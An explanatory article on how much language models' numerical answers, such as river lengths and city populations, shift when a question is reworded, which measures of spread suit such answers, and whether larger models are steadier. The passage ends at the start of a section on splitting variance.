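# How much language models' numerical answers change when a question is reworded, and whether larger models are steadier

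## How a number comes to depend on wording, and how the spread is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a very large body of writing and continues a text piece by piece. People use these models to look up quantities, estimate figures that nobody has published, solve word problems and put probabilities on events. The answer in each case is a number, which can change when the question is reworded. How much it changes is the model's wording sensitivity. Researchers measure this with rewordings, or paraphrases, which are versions of a question that use different words but ask for the same thing. Most users ask only once, so they never see the answers that other wordings would have produced.

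Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models for the lengths of 999 rivers, using three wordings with the same meaning for each river. For the Danube, the prompts were "What is the length of the Danube river in km?", "How many kilometers long is the Danube river?" and "Can you provide the length of the Danube river in kilometers?" The models sometimes gave different numbers for different wordings. To explain its measure of this spread, the paper uses a hypothetical model that answers 500, 1000 and 1500 to three such prompts.

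### From tokens to numbers

A language model reads and writes tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in its answer it computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model picks a token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps, a rule that *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) sets out for text in general. For the answer 290, in a model that writes one digit per token, it gives

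P(290) = P(2) × P(9 | 2) × P(0 | 29) × P(stop | 290),

where P(9 | 2) is the probability of a 9 once the 2 is in place. Every factor also depends on the prompt, and this is where wording gets in. Other words in the prompt are other inputs to the calculation, and any of the four probabilities can move.

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses the same product to train models on numerical data. In that set-up, the model may write only digits, most significant first, and must stop after a fixed number of them, so the probabilities of all possible numbers add up to one. An ordinary chat answer has no such restrictions, so the next token may be a digit of the answer, the word "about", or the first digit of a year.

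The number of steps depends on the model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and the early Llama models write each digit as a separate token, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. It therefore splits 2850 into two tokens, 285 and 0, while a Qwen model uses four. The token 285 can then mean 285, 2,850 or 285,000, depending on what comes after it.

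A model that writes from left to right can produce the leading digits before the size of the number is settled. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, point out that the choices that set the order of magnitude, where to put the decimal point and when to stop, often come late. When a model is about equally likely to stop or to write one more digit, it may give either a number or roughly ten times that number.

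Much of the information about a numerical answer is present in a model's internal state before it writes the first digit. Piskorz and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue, drew 100 samples of the next number for each series, and trained a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the outcome from Llama's internal state before the first digit. The probe got the order of magnitude right in over 90% of cases. It predicted the mean and median of the samples more accurately than the number Llama writes when it always takes the likeliest token. On series with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean or median and 0.015 for that number. The researchers suspect that this single written answer is more a by-product of the step-by-step procedure than a property of the distribution. Llama was forecasting rather than recalling facts, so the percentages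 may not carry over to questions such as the length of a river. But if the internal state holds most of the answer before the first digit, a rewording can also have most of its effect by then.

Models also favour some digits over others. Under Benford's law, the leading digit of many real-world numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% start with 1 and less than 5% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found the same skew in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. Mistral-7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread, and wrote too few 8s and 9s. When an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly towards small values. A model that knows little about a particular river probably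 has a similar bias when asked for a figure about it, though the experiment didn't include questions about rivers.

### Near-ties

The temperature, T, controls how the software picks each token. In effect, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a low T favours tokens that were already likely. At T = 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Most studies of wording use this method, called greedy decoding, because the same prompt should then give the same answer.

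A model that writes numbers one digit at a time might be asked for the length of an obscure river in kilometres. Under one wording, the first digit is 2 with probability 41% and 7 with probability 40%, and the remaining 19% is spread over other digits. In this simplified example, a 2 always leads to 290 and a 7 always leads to 740, so greedy decoding gives 290. If rewording the question moves two percentage points of probability from the 2 to the 7, the probabilities become 39% and 42%, and greedy decoding gives 740. The answer is now more than two and a half times as large, but the average of the distribution has moved by only 0.02 × (740 − 290) = 9 kilometres.

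A large shift in probability can also leave the greedy answer unchanged, as when a rewording cuts the probability of the 2 from 90% to 60%. Greedy answers therefore exaggerate small shifts near a tie and hide large ones elsewhere. The greedy answer also isn't always the most probable number. If the 41% probability of starting with a 2 had been spread over 210, 250, 290 and a dozen other lengths, greedy decoding would still have started with a 2, even though 740, at 40%, would have been by far the most probable single answer.

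Experiments on text support this account. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) added small disturbances to a model's internal state under greedy decoding. The text diverged within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the two leading tokens were close, and in none of 2,560 where the leading token was well ahead. Within the range tested, larger disturbances caused more changes where the tokens were close and still none where one was well ahead. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) changed the wording instead of the internal state, making small edits to French questions with a set of candidate answers, and found a similar pattern. Answers that flipped from right to wrong came mostly from questions on which the top two candidates had been nearly level before the edit. Neither experiment asked for quantities. A flip can matter more for quantities,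 because two neighbouring candidates for the next digit may lead to answers that differ by hundreds of kilometres.

### Wording, chance and error

Sampling variability is a second source of differing answers, unrelated to wording. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can give different numbers on different runs. In the river example at T = 1, the first wording produces 290 in 41% of runs and 740 in 40%, and the second wording produces them in 39% and 42%. Anyone who ran each wording once and got 290 and then 740 would probably blame the wording, and would almost certainly be wrong. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this variability when two answers are almost equally likely. At T = 0.1, the odds of 41 to 40 become about 56 to 44, even though nearly all other choices are consistent from run to run at that temperature.

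Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used greedy decoding so that they could attribute differences between rewordings to the model and not to random draws. This is sound practice, but greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server handling several requests together may add the same terms in a different order than it would for one request alone, and a difference in the last bit can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) sent one fixed prompt to the model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four batches. The output diverged from the original at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but matched it in the other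 three batches. A test of one prompt shows that this can happen, but not how often.

How often repeated runs of the same prompt give different answers depends partly on the number format used in the computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across different graphics processors and batch sizes. Results varied substantially in the coarse 16-bit format BF16 and hardly at all in the 32-bit format FP32. Researchers who use a model over the internet cannot choose the format. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) asked models to estimate the strength of causal effects as numbers, 25 times at temperature zero, and the results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 still varied considerably. A study that runs each wording once on a commercial service will therefore count some of this noise as wording sensitivity. Repeating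 every wording several times corrects for this and lets researchers split the total variance into a share due to wording and a share due to chance.

Error is separate from wording sensitivity. If a river is 2,850 kilometres long, a model that answers 4,000 in all three wordings has no wording sensitivity but is wrong every time. A model that answers 2,700, 2,850 and 3,000 is less steady but far more useful. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) makes the same point: "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong." Lehmann and colleagues score error separately, using the symmetric absolute percentage error, which divides the distance between the answer and the truth by the average of the two. It ranges from 0, for an exact answer, to a maximum of 2. The model that always answers 4,000 scores 1,150 / 3,425, or about 0.34, and the less steady one averages about 0.04.

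A spread of zero can even result from a lack of knowledge, because a model that has learned nothing about a river may give the same round figure, such as 1,000, however the question is worded. A low spread is good evidence of knowledge only if the answers also vary with the true values from river to river.

### Model size and model family

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. Researchers give it in billions, so 8B means eight billion parameters. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer has trained in broadly the same way. Lehmann and colleagues tested ten models from four families: Llama 3 (1B and 8B), OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 32B), Qwen3 (1.7B, 8B and 32B) and Mistral (7B and 24B).

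Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B share a developer and most of their training recipe. Llama3-1B differs from Qwen3-32B in size, training text and how it splits numbers into tokens, so a difference in steadiness between those two could come from any of these. A chart of ten models in order of size mixes comparisons within and between model families.

### Measures of spread

Let a model give n answers to n rewordings of one question, with mean μ. The crudest measure of spread is the range, the largest answer minus the smallest. It is easy to read, it hangs entirely on two answers, and it can only grow as researchers add rewordings. The standard deviation uses all the answers:

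σ = √( Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / n ).

This is the population formula. The sample formula divides by n − 1 instead of n, because a small sample tends to understate the spread of all the answers that could have been collected. Both formulas give a result in the same units as the answers. A standard deviation of 400 is huge for the height of a building in metres but negligible for the population of a country, so averaging standard deviations over a mixed set of questions isn't meaningful.

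The coefficient of variation (CV) divides the standard deviation by the mean, which removes the units: CV = σ / μ. For 500, 1000 and 1500, the mean is 1000 and the population standard deviation is 408, so the CV is 0.41. The sample formula, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, gives a standard deviation of 500 and a CV of 0.50. Lehmann and colleagues give a CV of 0.4 for this example, which fits the population formula. With three answers, the sample formula always gives a CV nearly a quarter larger, so a reader comparing CVs across studies needs to know which formula each used.

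The measure has become common. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to predict the performance of algorithms under three prompt formulations and found average coefficients of variation (CVs) of 11 to 26%, depending on the model. However, one formulation asks for the numbers directly, another leads the model through steps of reasoning, and the third asks for a confidence interval over repeated runs. The percentages therefore include the effect of somewhat different tasks as well as different wording.

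When no answer is negative, the population CV of n answers cannot exceed √(n − 1), and the sample CV cannot exceed √n. The CV reaches these limits when one answer is positive and the rest are zero. For three answers, the population limit is √2, about 1.41, and the CV becomes less sensitive to the size of an outlier well before reaching it. The answers 100, 100 and 1000 have a CV of 1.06. Replacing the 1000 with 100,000 raises the CV only to 1.41, although the outlier is now a thousand times the other answers instead of ten times. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a CV of 224% for one statement over five runs. If the scores cannot be negative and the paper used the sample formula, this is √5, the highest possible CV for five scores. Four zeros and one positive score of any size would produce it.

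When answers can be positive or negative, the CV has no upper limit and the problem is worse, because the mean can be close to zero even when the answers are not. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) computed CVs for a model's gain in accuracy from 17 kinds of meaningless filler text. In one setting, the average gain was near zero and the CV was 7.4. The paper rightly interprets the CV only in settings where the average is clearly different from zero.

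Bounded scales cause another distortion. If three rewordings of a question lead a model to put the chance of rain at 2, 4 and 6%, the CV is 0.41. If the same questions asked for the chance of a dry day, the equivalent answers would be 98, 96 and 94%, and the CV would be 0.02, even though the underlying estimates are the same. Probabilities and ratings therefore need different measures of spread.

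The CV also makes sense only for quantities where zero means none of the thing being measured. Temperatures of 5, 10 and 15 °C have a CV of 0.41, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit (41, 50 and 59) have a CV of 0.15. For calendar years, the CV is misleadingly small. Answers of 1400, 1500 and 1600 for the date of one building have a CV of only 0.05, which for river lengths would mean close agreement. Lengths, heights and populations do have a true zero, so the CV is a reasonable choice for them as long as the answers stay within a factor of two or three of each other.

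When answers differ more widely, the standard deviation of their base-10 logarithms is a better measure. The answers 100, 100 and 1000 have logarithms of 2, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.47, while 100, 100 and 100,000 have logarithms of 2, 2 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The score appropriately triples, because the outlier is three orders of magnitude away instead of one. Converting the answers from kilometres to miles doesn't change the score, and for answers that are close together it is about 0.43 times the CV. The measure can't be used if any answer is zero, because zero has no logarithm. It also exaggerates differences between very small answers. On this scale, 0.01 and 1 are as far apart as 1,000 and 100,000, even if both 0.01 and 1 are negligible to the user.

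When each question has many answers, a more robust measure of spread is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) divided by the median, which Piskorz and colleagues use. A few extreme answers among a hundred barely affect this ratio. With only three answers, the quartiles depend on how the software interpolates, so the ratio means little.

Other measures consider only whether answers match, not how far apart they are. The simplest is the number of distinct answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses it for multiple-choice questions. On average, 70 to 85% of questions received the same answer across all rewordings, and the other 15 to 30% received two or more different answers. The share of questions with more than one answer is called the disagreement rate.

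Faghih and colleagues add three finer measures. Here pₗ is the share of a question's k rewordings that received the answer l. The modal share is the largest pₗ. The chance that two rewordings drawn at random disagree is 1 − Σpₗ². The normalised entropy is −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log k, which is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when all k differ. If two of three rewordings agree, the measures are 0.67, 0.44 and 0.58.

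Four invented sets of answers, with population formulas throughout, show how far the measures can part company.

| Answers | Range | Standard deviation | CV | Standard deviation of log₁₀ | Distinct values | Normalised entropy | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990, 1000, 1010 | 20 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 500, 1000, 1500 | 1,000 | 408 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
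| 100, 100, 1000 | 900 | 424 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 100, 100, 100,000 | 99,900 | 47,093 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Entropy and modal share depend only on whether answers match, so a model that answers 990, 1000 and 1010 scores as the least steady possible with three answers, while one that answers 100, 100 and 100,000 scores as steadier. That ranking is absurd for the length of a river but reasonable for a sum with one correct result, because 1010 in place of 1000 is just as wrong as 100,000. Matching measures therefore suit calculated answers, and distance measures suit estimates. One model may be steadier than another on one type of measure but not on the other.

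Counting matches also requires deciding what counts as a match. Faghih and colleagues treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer to a mathematical problem. For factual questions, they grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compare the grades. Two rewordings that produce different wrong numbers therefore count as agreeing. The resulting disagreement rate measures how often correctness changes, so it is lower than it would be if every changed number counted.

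### How many rewordings are enough

Testing only three rewordings can understate the spread, because they are a small sample of the possible wordings. Suppose that 80% of all reasonable wordings of a question lead a model to answer 290 and the other 20% lead it to answer 740. The CV over all these wordings is 0.47. A researcher who tries three at random will get three identical answers, and therefore a CV of zero, 52% of the time. The rest of the time the CV will be 0.48 or 0.36. Over many such questions, the recorded CV averages about 0.22, less than half the true value.

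Using a thousand questions reduces the noise in that average but leaves it just as far below the true value. When every model gets the same three wordings, the estimates are too low for all of them, so the ranking of models may still be correct. Comparisons between studies that use different numbers of wordings are riskier, especially for disagreement rates. On the same 80–20 question, three random wordings produce a disagreement 48% of the time, and eight produce one 83% of the time. Faghih and colleagues had about eight rewordings per question on one of their sets of mathematics problems, so their disagreement rates on that set would be higher than those of a study with three wordings, even if the models were equally steady.

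*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many wordings to use. It treats a model's score as a random variable over all the ways of presenting a test without changing its meaning. It then looks for the smallest number of variants, n, whose mean score lies within a margin ε of the mean over all variants, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The variance must meet the same condition. The paper sets ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.1, and uses 100 variants to stand in for the full set, which nobody can list. The required n varied by benchmark and model, so there is no standard number to recommend. A number of variants large enough for Llama-3.1-8B was also large enough for Llama-3.3-70B, so the smaller model could serve as a cautious guide for the larger one.

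Their scores are accuracies over hundreds or thousands of questions, and their variants include changes to spacing, to the order of options and to the worked examples in the prompt, so none of their numbers applies directly to a question about a single river. Measuring the spread of a single numerical answer should take more wordings, if anything, because there is no averaging over questions to steady it. *State of What Art?*, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with an average of at least 175 valid paraphrases of the instruction per task on two of its three benchmarks. With that many, it could show that the same model sometimes came first under one wording and last under an equivalent one. Studies of numerical answers that use only three wordings have very little data from which to estimate the spread.

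### Getting the number out of the text

These formulas need numbers, but models answer in sentences, so a small program called a parser searches each response for a figure. Its rules affect the measured spread. If a model answers 2,850 kilometres twice and 1,771 miles once, it has given the same length three times, but a parser that ignores units records a CV of 0.20. If a model gives a city's population as "8.1 million" in one response and "8,100,000" in another, a parser that reads the first as 8.1 records a difference of six orders of magnitude.

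Lehmann and colleagues' parser converts units, assumes the requested unit when the response names none, and expands "k" and "million". If a response contains several numbers, the parser keeps the one closest to the true value. They chose this rule because models sometimes began sentences with "In 2023", and the parser should not mistake the year for a population. But because the rule depends on the true value, it can still select the year. If a college has 1,900 students and the model writes that in 2023 it had 2,600, the parser records 2,023. Wherever the rule applies, it can only reduce the error, and since it pulls the answers to all three wordings towards the same true value, it will usually reduce the spread as well.

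Some responses contain no number at all. *Linear-LLM-SCM* reports no result for Llama 3.1 8B on one problem because the model produced no equations that the program could read. Lehmann and colleagues deliberately penalize a model that gives a number for one wording but not for another, by entering a zero for the missing answer. Two identical answers and one missing answer give a CV of 0.71, well above the 0.41 for answers of 500, 1000 and 1500. Most of their models failed to give a number in 2% of cases or fewer, but Llama3-8B gave no usable number in 11.4% of cases on average and in 47.6% on its worst set of questions. The much smaller Llama3-1B failed in 3.7% of cases on average, and OLMo2-1B never failed. The CV for Llama3-8B therefore partly reflects missing answers, and how often answers are missing does not follow model size.

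## Looked-up facts: the same quantity asked for in three wordings

The question about the Danube comes from an experiment on ten kinds of quantity. Lehmann and colleagues took 7,353 values from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and asked ten models for each value in three wordings, which makes about 22,000 answers per model. They needed the numbers mainly for another experiment, in which the models had to say which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities is bigger, so they discuss the effect of wording on the numbers only in an appendix. They presented the paper at a conference in Rabat in March 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. The largest has 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the commercial systems most people use.

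The table gives two of the three wordings for each quantity, with X for the name.

| Entities | Number | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 118 | What is the atomic number of X? | How many protons does X have? |
| Buildings | 1,000 | What is the height of the building X in meters? | How tall is the X building in meters? |
| Cities | 1,000 | What is the population size of X, including its metropolitan area? | Please state the population of X, including its metropolitan area. |
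| Countries | 196 | What is the number of inhabitants in X as of 2023? | Please state the population of X in 2023. |
| Mountains | 997 | What is the height of X in meters above sea level? | What is the altitude of X expressed in meters above sea level? |
| Chili peppers | 45 | Please state the Scoville Heat Unit value of the X pepper. | How spicy is the X pepper in terms of Scoville Heat Units? |
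| People | 999 | How many social media followers does X have in total? | Provide only the total number of social media followers for X across all platforms. |
| Rivers | 999 | What is the length of the X river in km? | How many kilometers long is the X river? |
| Stadiums | 999 | What is the seating capacity of the X stadium? | How many spectators can the X stadium accommodate? |
| Universities | 1,000 | How many students are enrolled at X? | What is the total student enrollment at X? |

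The models had a standing instruction to answer as briefly as possible, and they used greedy decoding with any reasoning mode switched off. For each quantity, the researchers started with the entities with the most-viewed pages. Training text probably covers these better than it covers minor rivers and provincial stadiums, so the spread on obscure entities is likely to be larger than the measured spread.

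Two of the ten sets go beyond simple rewording. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in its atoms, but a model must have learned this to answer both questions alike. In the stadium set, the number of seats differs from the number of spectators if the ground has standing areas. Borussia Dortmund's ground holds about 81,000 people with its standing terraces and about 66,000 when everyone has a seat. A model could correctly answer 66,000, 81,000 and 66,000 to the three wordings and have a CV of 0.10, while a model that had learned only one of the figures would have a CV of zero. Better knowledge of stadiums can therefore look like sensitivity to wording, which would make the larger models seem less steady if they know more.

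### Spread and model size

Lehmann and colleagues computed a CV from the three answers for every entity and every model. They report that CVs generally fall as models grow. Their evidence is a set of violin plots, one for each model on each quantity. Each plot is a smoothed outline whose width shows how many entities have a given CV, with a line at the median.

The paper shows the medians only as these lines, without a table of values or a significance test, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its strength. The description would fit a fall in the median from 0.30 to 0.05 or from 0.06 to 0.05. Words such as "tend" and "generally" also allow for exceptions.

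With only three answers per entity, the median CV can also miss a lot of variation. The CV is zero whenever all three answers match, so a model that gives matching answers for 55% of rivers has a median of zero, the same as a model that never varies, however much its answers differ on the other 45%. The shape of the violin plot shows the difference, and the researchers say they based their conclusion on the shapes as well as the medians.

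Each column of plots shows one model family, which allows comparisons between models with similar training. On the comparison questions, larger models also chose the same entity across wordings more often.

### Error and model size

To measure error, Lehmann and colleagues kept only one of the three answers, the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to the model that wrote it. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

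perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

An answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.58, and an answer the model was certain to write has a perplexity of 1. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity means scoring each model on its most confident answer. If more confident answers tend to be more accurate, someone who asks in only one wording should expect somewhat larger errors than the paper reports.

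For a true value y and an answer ŷ, the symmetric absolute percentage error (SMAPE) is

SMAPE(y, ŷ) = |ŷ − y| / ((|ŷ| + |y|) / 2).

An answer that is too large or too small by a factor of r scores 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is 0.67 for a factor of two, 1.64 for a factor of ten and 1.96 for a factor of a hundred. Like the CV of three answers, this measure hardly distinguishes large errors from extremely large ones.

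Larger models had lower errors, but Lehmann and colleagues call the trend mild, and even the largest models made significant errors. Every model did best on atomic numbers and worst on social media followers. The result for atomic numbers is unsurprising, because there are only 118 elements, their numbers never change and any chemistry textbook lists them. The follower question asks for a total over several platforms, and follower counts change constantly, so a model may be wrong simply because its training text is older than the database entry. Errors on river lengths and mountain heights were generally lower than on followers but still well above zero.

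All three wordings of the city question ask for the population including the metropolitan area, but the paper gives the true value for Palermo as about 674,000, which is roughly the population of the city proper. The metropolitan area has about 1.2 million people. A model that answered 1.2 million to all three wordings would have a CV of zero and an error of about 0.56. If other cities in the set have the same mismatch, the city errors are too high for the models that follow the question most closely, but the CVs are unaffected.

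The researchers also measured accuracy by how often a model's own numbers put two entities in the right order. Accuracy on this measure was not linked to model size, and Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did better than much larger models. However, the researchers dropped every comparison in which a model had failed to give a valid answer, and Llama3-8B failed far more often than any other model. If it mostly failed on entities it knew little about, its remaining comparisons were easier than those the other models faced.

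If steadiness improves more with model size than accuracy does, part of the gain in steadiness must come from models giving the same wrong number for all three wordings. The paper's plots don't show how large that part is.

A model can also give a different number for the same entity when the task changes. Lehmann and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason in writing before comparing two entities, and printed a few examples of this reasoning next to the numbers the models had given when asked directly.

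| Model | Entity | True value | Asked directly | In written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Mount Davis | 979 m | 2,160 m | 1,482 m |
| Qwen3-32B | Grand Colombier | 1,534 m | 1,686 m | 1,547 m |
| Qwen3-32B | Breg (river) | 49 km | 120 km | about 30 km |
| Qwen3-32B | Krka (river) | 73 km | 76 km | about 70 km |
| Qwen3-8B | Dragon's Breath (pepper) | 2,480,000 | 1,000,000 | about 2.5 million |
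| Qwen3-8B | Trinidad Scorpion Butch T (pepper) | 1,463,700 | 1,400,000 | about 1.4 million |

One of the two largest models in the study gave a length for the Breg that was four times as great in one setting as in the other. Its direct answer has a SMAPE of 0.84 for the Breg and 0.04 for the Krka. The entities whose values changed least also have the two smallest direct errors in the table, as one would expect if having learned a fact makes a model's answer steadier. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate patterns in the reasoning, and six values are far too few to measure how often this happens. The reasoning also gives a model many more tokens in which to correct its answer, so wording is not the only difference between the two columns.

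### Missing answers

Several scoring choices could have created the size trend or hidden part of it. The easiest to quantify is the rule that records a missing answer as zero. If one answer is missing and the other two are identical, the CV is 0.71. If two are missing, it is 1.41. If all three are missing, the mean is zero and the CV is undefined, so a model is penalized for missing answers only when it answers at least one of the wordings.

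The last column of the table shows how much the rule could add to a model's average CV, based on the failure rates that Lehmann and colleagues report. The calculation assumes that the failure rate counts single responses, that the numbers a model does give always agree, and that no entity loses all three answers. Each missing answer raises the CV by 0.71, so the average CV would be 3 × 0.71, or about 2.1, times the failure rate.

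| Model | Average failure rate | Worst set of questions | Average CV from missing answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 3.7% | 19.2% | 0.08 |
| Llama3-8B | 11.4% | 47.6% | 0.24 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.00 |
| OLMo2-32B | 2.0% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.02 |
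| Mistral-24B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.00 |

For Llama3-8B, missing answers alone could produce an average CV of 0.24, even if the numbers the model did give for each entity agreed. On its worst set of questions, the median could also be badly wrong. If the failures in that set were random, 86% of entities would lose at least one answer, and those with at least one answer left would have a CV of at least 0.71. If the model instead failed on all three wordings for the same entities, the rule would add nothing to the CV. The paper doesn't report how the failures were distributed across entities.

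The rule's effect on the size trend depends on the family. In Llama 3, the larger model failed three times as often, so the rule makes that model look less steady than it is and the trend look weaker. The same is true of OLMo 2, where only the 32B model failed noticeably. In Mistral, the rule makes the trend look slightly stronger. Across families, it also makes the step from medium to large models look bigger, because Llama3-8B is one of the four medium models and the study has no larger Llama.

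Qwen3 gives the clearest test of whether larger models are steadier, because none of its three models failed in more than 0.4% of cases on average. If the Qwen3 column of plots shows a clear fall in spread from 1.7B to 32B, almost none of that fall would be due to missing answers. Recalculating the CVs without the missing answers and reporting the failures separately would remove the problem for every family.

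### The parser and numerical precision

The parser keeps the number nearest the true value, which usually makes answers look more consistent but can also make matching answers look different. Suppose a model answers one wording with "12,000 students" and another with "12,000 students, 9,000 of them undergraduates", and the true value in Wikidata is 9,500. The parser records 12,000 for the first and 9,000 for the second, although the model gave the same total both times.

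The rule most affects models that often write more than one number, and Lehmann and colleagues don't report which models did. If small models more often ignored the instruction to be brief, the parser mostly made small models look steadier, and the true trend is steeper than the plots show. If large models more often added a year or a second unit, the plots exaggerate the trend. Keeping the first number with the right unit would avoid relying on the true answer, but it would misread some responses.

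A parser that is too strict causes the opposite error. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five systems on 3,600 word problems and restated the quantities in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2 or 2 m and 200 cm. The first parser recorded widespread failures, mostly because it could not read answers in the form 8.23 × 10³. Once the responses were cleaned up with a fixed procedure, the systems gave the same value for every version of a problem in 85 to 98% of cases. The prompts contained all the numbers needed for the calculations, so the percentages provide little evidence about recall. But any study that extracts numbers automatically can count a difference in notation as a difference in value.

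Precision also varied with size in this experiment. Lehmann and colleagues ran the three largest models, Mistral-24B, OLMo2-32B and Qwen3-32B, with 8-bit parameters and the other seven with 16-bit ones. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds every parameter more coarsely. The rounding happens once, before the first question, so it adds no randomness between wordings, but it produces a slightly different and often slightly worse model. If the rounding makes near-ties between tokens more common, the three largest models would have been steadier at 16 bits, and the true size trend is a little steeper than the published one.

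Going from 8 to 16 bits per parameter would probably make answers little steadier, since going from roughly 4 to 8 bits brought no gain when Atta-Duncan tested Qwen3.5-9B. The model gave the same value for every version of a problem 94.2% of the time at 4 bits and 93.5% at 8 bits, with overlapping margins of error. However, recalling a fact may be more sensitive to reduced precision than calculating from given numbers.

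Of these choices, only the parser could plausibly have produced much of the trend on its own, and only if large models wrote several numbers far more often than small ones. The missing answers and the lower precision mostly put larger models at a disadvantage. Spread therefore probably does fall with size in these four families, but how much it falls is unknown.

### Units, stray numbers and languages

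The wordings in this experiment always fix the unit where one is needed, but everyday questions may not. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models answer in kilometres when asked for distances between German cities and in miles for American ones. Accuracy was highest when the unit in the question matched local custom, and fell sharply when the question asked for food prices per pound in a country that uses kilograms. Changing the unit is not quite a rewording, because the model may have to convert a remembered figure, but a user who wants to know a distance is still asking the same question. A CV from wordings that share a unit leaves out this variation.

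*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding* (2025) found that irrelevant numbers in the prompt altered models' internal representations of numerical attributes and made their answers less reliable, particularly in smaller models. This is one possible reason for the size trend, since rewording a question can add or remove a number, such as a year. It cannot explain the differences between Lehmann and colleagues' country questions, because all three wordings mention 2023.

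Asking in another language is a more drastic change. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asks parallel questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each in five languages, and many of the answers are statistics. However, the number of questions can exaggerate the amount of evidence. Of the Nigerian questions, 81 draw on a single survey report, so a model that has memorised one table can answer many of them. The 196 country populations that Lehmann and colleagues use could have a similar weakness. If a model learned most of them from one widely copied list, they amount to far fewer than 196 independent tests of its steadiness.

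*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests newer models on general trivia, where most answers are names. It estimates how much a question's template shifts the odds that a model recalls the fact. The standard deviation of these shifts, in log-odds, was 1.04 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.31 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 1.21 for an 8B version of Qwen3 trained further for reasoning. If a model recalls a fact half the time under an average template, a template one standard deviation more favourable would raise that rate to 74% for Llama 3.2, 79% for Qwen 3.5 and 77% for the Qwen3 version.

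By this measure, the smallest of the three models was the least sensitive to wording. This is weak evidence against a size trend, because the models also differ in training and range only from 3B to 8B. The estimates also depend on the prior, the starting assumption about how large the effects of wording could be. With a broader prior, which allows for larger effects, they rise to 1.12, 1.49 and 1.40. The order stays the same, but the gap between the 3B and 8B models grows from 0.17 to 0.28.

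## Open estimates: separating the effect of wording from random variation

The length of a river is on record, so if a model gives three different lengths, at least two are wrong. But many everyday questions have no recorded answer, such as how long 25 deliveries around downtown San Francisco take. That depends on traffic, parking and the distance between stops. A model may assume light traffic on one run and heavy traffic on the next, and both answers can be reasonable.

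Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, separate such changes of assumption from the effect of wording by running every wording many times. They divide the variation in a model's answers into a part due to what the user asked for, a part due to how the user worded it, and a remainder that persists when the prompt stays the same. Their first version covered 15 questions. The revised version, for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covered about eight times as many and changed some of the terms. The terms below are the revised ones.

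### Splitting the variance

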